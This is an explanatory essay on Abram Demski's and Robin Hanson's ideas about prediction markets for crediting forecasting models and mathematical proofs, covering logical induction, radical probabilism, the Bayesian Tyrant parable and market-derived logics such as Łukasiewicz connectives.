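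Demski also conceded that these tricks refute his claim about a finite pool. He said the winnings need some kind of normalization, but he didn't know how to do it. One obvious method would be to divide a fixed pool among all the models, but each new model would then take currency from earlier contributors, which he had fixed the old prices to avoid.

The commenter's remedy was to charge for submissions and reward models only for predicting data that arrives afterwards, so that nobody would earn anything for a model that merely stored the history. Demski replied that this "defeats the whole point", because people would have no reason to submit an algorithm when they could bet as it recommends. He is right that the remedy would remove the credit for explaining old facts. But under his scheme, a model's creator can spend the reward before the model has been tested on any outcome the creator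 didn't already know.

### Computing time and calendar time

Demski also points out that the replay needs a rule for how much computing a model may do before each past bet. He could let every model finish all its calculations at the beginning of time, imitating Solomonoff induction, but then nobody would have a reason to find models that run quickly. He would rather let forecasts improve as the replay goes on, as they do in logical induction, but he sees no principle for converting days of human trading into steps of computation.

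The exchange rate between market history and computing time can determine who gets credit. Suppose a weather model needs 1,000 hours of computing before its first forecast, and the market took one year to correct its mistakes about the weather. If the model gets one hour of computing per day of history, it starts betting after almost three years, when no mistakes are left to correct. If it gets ten hours per day of history, it starts after 100 days and profits from most of the year. Demski calls this a basic conceptual problem and thinks a solution could be quite interesting.

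### Proofs of what everyone already believes

For the other problem, Demski imagines one big prediction market for all of mathematics, in which the profession judges people by the "MathBucks" they accumulate. Proofs settle the bets, and someone who finds a proof can buy contracts on the conjecture before publishing. But mathematicians are often confident of a conjecture long before anyone can prove it. If the price is already 98 cents, the person who proves it gains 2 cents per contract, a return of about 2%, for what may be years of work.

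Hanson gives a hypothetical example in which a small margin like this does pay for research. A foundation spends millions subsidising a market on the mass of the electron neutrino. A laboratory spends $300,000 on an experiment which shows that a mass above 0.1 electronvolts is very unlikely. The market prices that outcome at 4%. The laboratory secretly bets against it until the price falls to 2.5%, publishes, begins to sell when the price has dropped to 0.7%, and makes $400,000. At those prices it gains about two and a half cents per contract, so it must tie up roughly $15 million. A well-funded laboratory might manage that, but a young mathematician who joined Demski's market as its thousandth user would have only a thousandth of a unit to bet.

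Mathematicians could also bet on details that are hard to know without the proof, such as which related conjectures it settles or what method it uses. Demski thinks this would make more work for them and still wouldn't pay them in proportion to their contribution.

Demski first hoped that time travel would solve the problem because a proof could become a model that bets on the conjecture before anyone else. But a much simpler model makes the same bet without a proof. If the contract opened at 50 cents and is now at 98, the simpler model has already gained 96%, and anyone can claim that gain today, which leaves only the last 2 cents for the eventual proof.

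The replay would also pay very little. If it takes 20 bits to specify the conjecture, the model starts with a millionth of a unit, and buying at 50 cents can at most double it. A model that included the proof would be longer and start with even less. Demski considers giving correct proofs a higher starting weight than other models, but says this feels like a hack and might still not reward their authors enough.

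Commenters made two other suggestions. One would let people use a proof to create winning contracts for free. The other, from the thread under Gooen's post, would raise a proof author's score each time the proof settled another question. This would suit methods with many uses, but someone would have to judge which later results depend on the proof.

### Leaving the verdict to historians

Hanson has proposed markets that could reward such contributions without turning them into models. In *Intellectual Prestige Futures*, he suggests trading assets whose payout depends on how historians in the distant future rank today's intellectuals, or their individual works. By then, the historians would know which lines of thought had proved fruitful. Compound interest would pay for their time, since one dollar grows to a million in 204 years at 7% a year after inflation. The historians would judge how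 influential someone *should* have been in helping the world find out what is true, so a scholar unfairly ignored in their own time could still rank highly.

To save money, the historians might evaluate only a random 1% of people, with market prices conditional on a person being chosen. Because the choice is random, these conditional prices avoid the bias that affects futarchy.

*Shoulda-Listened Futures* describes a more commercial version of this. Authors who feel neglected pay about $20 per work. Half buys a 1% chance of evaluation in a century or two, and the other half subsidises a market that estimates the result now. At a real return of 3%, $10 per work would give the historians nearly $20,000 for each evaluation after a century. They would have to redistribute a fixed total of attention among the submitted works, and Hanson accepts that some authors would therefore lose what others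 gain. This gives his proposal the normalization that Demski's lacks.

Historians could also credit the proof of a conjecture that everyone already believed. But they would have to be fairer than an author's contemporaries. A reader doubted this, asking whether a loyalist who opposed American independence would get a fairer hearing today than at the time. The winners of historical disputes shape the values of later generations. The reply was that some biases last, but most people expect others to fade, so neglected authors still have a better chance with later generations. Hanson suggests testing this now by asking independent groups of historians to reallocate attention among papers from a century or two ago and measuring how much their verdicts agree.

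## Markets as a model of reasoning in other posts

Demski also uses betting markets to develop radical probabilism. In these posts, the market represents a single mind, and its traders represent competing ways of forming beliefs. He asks what rules the traders should have to follow.

### A law that every bettor must be Bayesian

*The Bayesian Tyrant* is set in the kingdom of Estimor, where the King has founded a futarchy with himself as the only voter. His betting hall serves him well at first, finding the tax rate that raises the most revenue and forecasting a grain shortage early enough for him to buy from neighbouring countries. Then the King notices that a man Demski calls the Fool is making a lot of money but can't explain his success.

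Spies discover that the Fool runs back and forth between the hall and a tavern where people also bet. If a contract costs 40 cents at the tavern and 50 cents in the hall, he can buy it at the tavern and bet against it in the hall, paying 90 cents for a guaranteed $1. The King bans all betting outside the hall. The Fool comes back with calibration charts, which show how often events happen at each market price. Events priced at 90 cents happen only about 85% of the time, so a bet against one costs 10 cents and pays $1 in about 15% of cases, an expected return of about 50%.

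The King is disgusted that anyone should profit without bringing in outside information. He decrees that every bet must be a Kelly bet on a probability estimate that the trader registered in advance and has changed only by Bayes' rule. The paperwork drives most traders away, but the Fool stays and keeps winning. His registered model depends entirely on odds posted on a tree by the gamblers whom the law shut out, and he pays them as consultants. The King orders the Fool's arrest, but the guards turn out to be the Fool's comrades, and the King flees to a cousin whose own betting halls are thriving.

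Demski has the cousin make his argument. Money in a betting market flows to whoever offers the best odds. If Bayesian updating were always the best method, the traders who used it would get rich anyway and the law would add nothing. If another method is sometimes better, the law drives out the traders who use that method. The cousin wouldn't have minded a rule that enforced only Kelly betting and let traders choose their probabilities freely.

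Demski reads the traders in the parable as hypotheses and the law as the requirement that each hypothesis update by Bayes' rule. He would drop that requirement but still use Bayes' rule to shift weight between hypotheses. Each hypothesis would need consistent probabilities at any given time, but it could change them for any reason. Demski sees no reason to expect the hypotheses that follow Bayes' rule to win in the end, because further calculation can improve a forecast even without new evidence.

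Suppose one hypothesis assigns a 10% probability to each claim that a certain digit of π is a 7, and that probability stays fixed until someone announces the digit. A second hypothesis also starts at 10%, but its probability moves to 99% or 1% after an overnight calculation, before the announcement. If the second is right about ten digits, one of which is a 7, Bayes' rule multiplies its weight by about 23 relative to the first. The rule has favoured a hypothesis whose probabilities changed without any new observation. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar advantage for logical inductors, which outpace the deductive process that settles their bets.

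A strict Bayesian could reply that the result of the overnight calculation is also an observation, so the second hypothesis could have conditioned on it. The Fool treats the numbers on the tree in much the same way. But if any result of thinking counts as an observation, almost any change of mind can be made to fit the law, and the law then does little to distinguish good reasoning from bad.

One reader objected that the parable doesn't separate the faults of Bayes' rule from those of the King's bureaucracy. Demski agreed that the parable would have been stronger if the two were more closely connected. He had been thinking of an AI with Bayesian updating written into its code. Such a program runs more slowly because it has to calculate a fully coherent set of probabilities, and the paperwork represents that delay. The program also has to exclude useful components such as the calibration charts,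 which can correct other forecasts but can't make their own.

Another commenter argued that betting is a contest, and that a method for winning contests isn't necessarily a good way for a community to find the truth. The commenter favored better market rules, arguing that it is futile to impose Bayes' rule on competitors. Demski replied that a law requiring Bayes' rule would be a bad idea even without the paperwork, and asked what other mechanism the commenter had in mind.

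The trips to the tavern are the part of the parable Demski is least sure of, because nothing quite like them happens in logical induction. He meant them to represent the pressure on reasoners who disagree to reach agreement. In the earlier example, Anna gave the port closure a probability of 0.9 and Ben gave it 0.3. A bookmaker could buy a contract from Ben for 35 cents, sell it to Anna for 85, and keep 50 cents whatever happened. A reader asked why Anna should care that she and Ben jointly lose money if she is happy with her own bet.

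Demski replied that a group is weaker if outsiders can profit from its disagreements, and that Anna and Ben should already have bet with each other. Betting does solve the problem in their case. Once they have made their Kelly bets at 60 cents, Anna won't pay more than that for another contract and Ben won't sell one for less, so the bookmaker has nothing to gain. They now bet like a single Bayesian with an estimate of 0.6, although neither has changed their mind. Demski later added a narrower interpretation that does hold for logical induction: prices in separate markets should converge if the bets ever pay out.

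### Judges as traders with unlimited money

*Judgements* argues that predictions and evidence differ only in degree, whereas classical Bayesian reasoning treats predictions as coming from the reasoner and evidence as coming from the world. Demski starts with a market in which a trader with unlimited money takes the place of the judge who settles bets. If the port closes, this trader offers $1 for every contract on closure. Someone who bought at 30 cents gains 70 cents, and someone who sold short at 30 cents loses 70 cents buying the contract back for $1. If the port stays open, the rich trader sells at any price above zero, and the contracts become worthless. Either way, everyone gains or loses as much as they would have if a judge had settled the bets.

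Evidence can then move a price without settling the question. A trader might push the price only as far as 70 cents, or might run out of money on the way. Similarly, in Jeffrey's example, a glimpse of a cloth in poor light makes it more likely that the cloth is green, but not certain. An ordinary trade can also be both a prediction and evidence. If Alice buys at 40 cents, she is predicting that the price will rise, and her purchase is evidence that an earlier price of 30 cents was too low.

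The deductive process is the extreme case, a trader that spends whatever it takes to hold proved sentences at $1 and refuted ones at zero. A trader with unlimited money would usually ruin a market. If it held a price at 80 cents today and 20 cents tomorrow, everyone else could sell at 80 and buy back at 20, gaining 60 cents a contract on as many contracts as they liked. The deductive process never changes a price once it has fixed it, so it only transfers money from traders who bet against the eventual result to those who bet on it.

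Demski suggests that other traders could safely have unlimited money if nobody could exploit them in this way. One such trader might permanently keep the price of some sentence at 5 cents or above. But it couldn't share a market with the deductive process, because that process might refute the sentence, and everyone could then sell the trader unlimited worthless contracts at 5 cents each. Demski hasn't defined this kind of safety precisely. It has to be weaker than the logical induction criterion, under which traders can exploit any set of prices that never changes.

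He also describes "Occam traders", which look for short descriptions of sentences and buy each sentence in proportion to its simplicity. They make money whenever the deductive process proves a simple sentence they hold. The process will never settle some of the other sentences they hold, and their purchases only keep the prices of those higher than they would otherwise be. Demski somewhat trusts the preference for simplicity, so he counts their purchases as partial evidence.

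Traders range from collectors, who buy contracts they value for their own sake, to investors, who buy in order to sell at a profit. The deductive process is a pure collector, Occam traders are close to that end, and most of the others are investors. Demski rejects the view that investors are the heroes of a market and collectors are merely shortsighted, because the value investors pursue has to come from collectors. He doesn't expect a fully objective test of where a trader belongs on this range. People think of the deductive process as the truth, and are comfortable giving it unlimited money, because they already trust it.

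Demski applies this to philosophy, where an intuition can count for or against a theory but is too fallible to treat as an observation. Other intuitions and stronger kinds of evidence can overturn an intuition, just as later prices can show that an earlier one was wrong. He regards logical induction as a theory of how such judgements fit together over time.

A commenter objected that proofs can anchor prices in a market on mathematics, while a market in philosophical claims would rest only on the intuitions it started with. People with different intuitions would then reach different conclusions, even about consciousness or decision theory, where there ought to be an objective answer. Logical induction does little to answer this objection, because two logical inductors that use the same deductive process can disagree forever about sentences that the process never proves or disproves, although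 they will eventually agree about every sentence it does.

*Judgements* also suggests a way to train AI. Language models learn well from tasks with reliable feedback, such as mathematics, but for less clear-cut questions, Demski wants training to treat each argument as a judgement that provides some evidence and can itself be corrected.

### Proofs as trades

A reader commenting on *Time Travel Markets* suggested letting proofs enter the market as trades, to address the problem that markets underpay people who prove what everyone already believes. The scheme reverses the usual payouts, so a contract pays nothing if its sentence is true and $1 if it is false. Anyone can create contracts on axioms for free and convert a contract into an equivalent one, one logical step at a time. Someone who knows a proof can start with free contracts on the axioms and follow the proof until they hold a contract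 on the theorem, at no cost.

Inverted prices, where a contract pays out if its statement is false, suit this kind of trade. Suppose a proof uses the premises "A" and "if A then B" to conclude B. B can be false only if at least one premise is false, so the contracts on the two premises are together worth at least as much as the contract on B. The market can therefore accept both premise contracts in exchange for the contract on B without risking a loss.

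If a conjecture would trade at 98 cents in an ordinary market, the inverted contract sells for 2 cents. Someone with a proof can make contracts for nothing and sell as many as people will buy, so they need no capital. But if other traders would buy only 100 contracts before the price reached zero, the seller would earn less than $2. The market mechanism receives each conversion, and therefore the whole proof, but other traders don't see it, so the seller can profit without publishing the proof.

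The commenter compared the scheme to linear logic, in which a proof uses up its premises as a buyer uses up money, but doubted that the two were equivalent, since true statements cost nothing in the scheme. Demski replied that the researcher Sam Eisenstat had been working on something similar. He suspected an equivalence with linear logic but hadn't managed to make it work.

The commenter also hoped that the scheme could remove the deductive process from logical induction. Proofs would then come from many producers trading in separate markets. Whenever prices differed between two markets, traders would buy in one and sell in the other, so the markets would behave almost like a single market. The Fool's first trick has a more useful role here than in the parable.

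### Which logic a market produces

Demski wrote *Market Logic I* and a sequel on consecutive days during Inkhaven, a writing residency. He starts by noting that logical induction assumes classical logic, in which every statement is either true or false. The published version lets traders bet on every combination of sentences formed with "and", "or" and "not". An earlier draft got the same result with special exchange rules. For example, if a sentence costs 50 cents and its negation 45, a trader can buy both for 95 cents and hand them to the market-maker for $1. Trades like this push the two prices towards a total of $1, as probability theory requires. Demski concludes that logical induction can't be an argument for classical logic or classical probability, because its designers built them in.

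The usual betting argument for probability theory has the same weakness. Buying both contracts for a total of 95 cents guarantees a profit only if somebody eventually settles the question. Eisenstat privately worked out a version of logical induction based on intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume that "S or not S" holds for every statement S. In this version, the two prices don't have to add up to $1, but they follow classical probability when conditioned on "S or not S".

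Demski instead tries to start with no logic and see which one emerges. His market trades any kind of good, as long as its price stays between zero and $1, and a new good can appear every day. Traders can arrive over time, with starting budgets that halve from one newcomer to the next. A reader asked how this fits the post's $1 limit on all the money in the economy. The halving budgets do stay within that limit, but Demski also lets newcomers bring other goods and doesn't say what limits those. Evidence can enter when someone permanently fixes a good's price, but a rich enough trader could do the same, as in *Judgements*.

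A trade that can't lose, whatever happens to prices, corresponds to implication. A ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow is worth at least as much as one that pays $1 only if it rains after a cloudy morning, so the owner of the second ticket should be willing to swap it for the first, just as "rain and morning clouds" implies "rain". A dollar corresponds to "true" because it is worth at least as much as any good, and a contract that never pays corresponds to "false".

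In this logic, selling a good short corresponds to negating it. In the earlier example with Alice, Bob had 30 cents and received 70 for selling one share short, which gave him $1 that he has to keep as collateral. His position is therefore worth $1 minus the price of the good, or 30 cents at first and 50 cents if the price drops to 50. Shorting that position would give $1 minus ($1 minus the price), which is the original good again, so "not not G" is equivalent to G.

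The sequel defines two versions of "or" and two of "and" as contracts that the holder can redeem at any time. With G priced at 70 cents and H at 40, the four contracts pay as follows.

| Contract | Payment | G with H | G with "not G" | G with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G ∨ H ("or") | the dearer of the two | 70 cents | 70 cents | 70 cents |
| G ⊕ H ("or") | the sum of the prices, up to $1 | $1 | $1 | $1 |
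| G ∧ H ("and") | the cheaper of the two | 40 cents | 30 cents | 70 cents |
| G ⊗ H ("and") | the sum minus $1, but never below zero | 10 cents | nothing | 40 cents |

In classical logic, "G or not G" is always true and "G and not G" is always false. Both rules hold here for ⊕ and ⊗, while ∨ and ∧ give the two statements values of 70 and 30 cents. But ⊕ and ⊗ break another classical rule, because combining G with itself gives a different value from G alone. These are the connectives of Łukasiewicz logic, which allows degrees of truth between false and true. Demski noted the match for negation in his first post. In the sequel he said only that the whole system looked very similar to one he had recently used in a post about truth, and that he hadn't checked all the details. ⊗ also gives some support to his hunch about linear logic, since using a premise twice lowers the value more than using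 it once.

Demski acknowledges that he introduced a bias into the market by limiting prices to $1. Because of this limit, $1 of collateral always covers a short, which makes a good and its negation add up to $1. Eisenstat's version doesn't have that property.

The contracts also fit degrees of truth better than they fit probabilities. For example, say two bets on fair coins cost 50 cents each. Both coins land heads only a quarter of the time, but the holder of the ∧ contract can redeem it before the toss for a bet worth 50 cents. The ⊗ contract pays nothing before the toss, so its holder waits and collects $1 a quarter of the time. A commenter described an earlier scheme that avoids the problem by treating every payout as all or nothing. It relies on the rule that P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B), which for the coins is 50 + 50 = 25 + 75.

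Demski calls his result a logic of vagueness, suited to informal ideas that nobody has made precise yet. He thinks it can help with the theory of truth. "This sentence is false" can't consistently be either true or false, but a market can price both it and its negation at 50 cents.

Demski believes that these operations can approximate any contract of the kind he considers, but he gives no proof and hadn't found a good reference for one. The connectives alone can't produce a contract that always pays 50 cents, because if every good is priced at either zero or $1, any combination of them also pays zero or $1. Demski does allow fractional purchases, so a trader could get that payoff by holding half a dollar. He still wants to work out when a market would come to treat its goods classically.

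Another comment corrected his notation for a market-maker who accepts money for nothing. The correction matters because in ordinary logic, whatever follows from no premises is a theorem, while in the market, owning nothing is worth zero and so corresponds to "false", from which everything follows.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, also object to what logical induction assumes. They want an explanation of why people trust particular formal theories, ideally that those theories make money in the market. Their market replaces proofs with a game. One example is the false claim that some whole number is at least as large as every whole number. The claim looks true if you only check numbers up to some limit, because the limit is at least as large as all of them. In the game, someone who bets on the claim has to name candidates, say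 1,000, and the opponent answers with 1,001. The bet then depends on whether 1,000 is at least 1,001, which anyone can check.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that the price of every sentence in this market converges, and that it converges to $1 if some computer program can win the game for that sentence against every other program. If neither side has such a program, they can't say what the final price means, but they show that it can't be a probability in the traditional sense.
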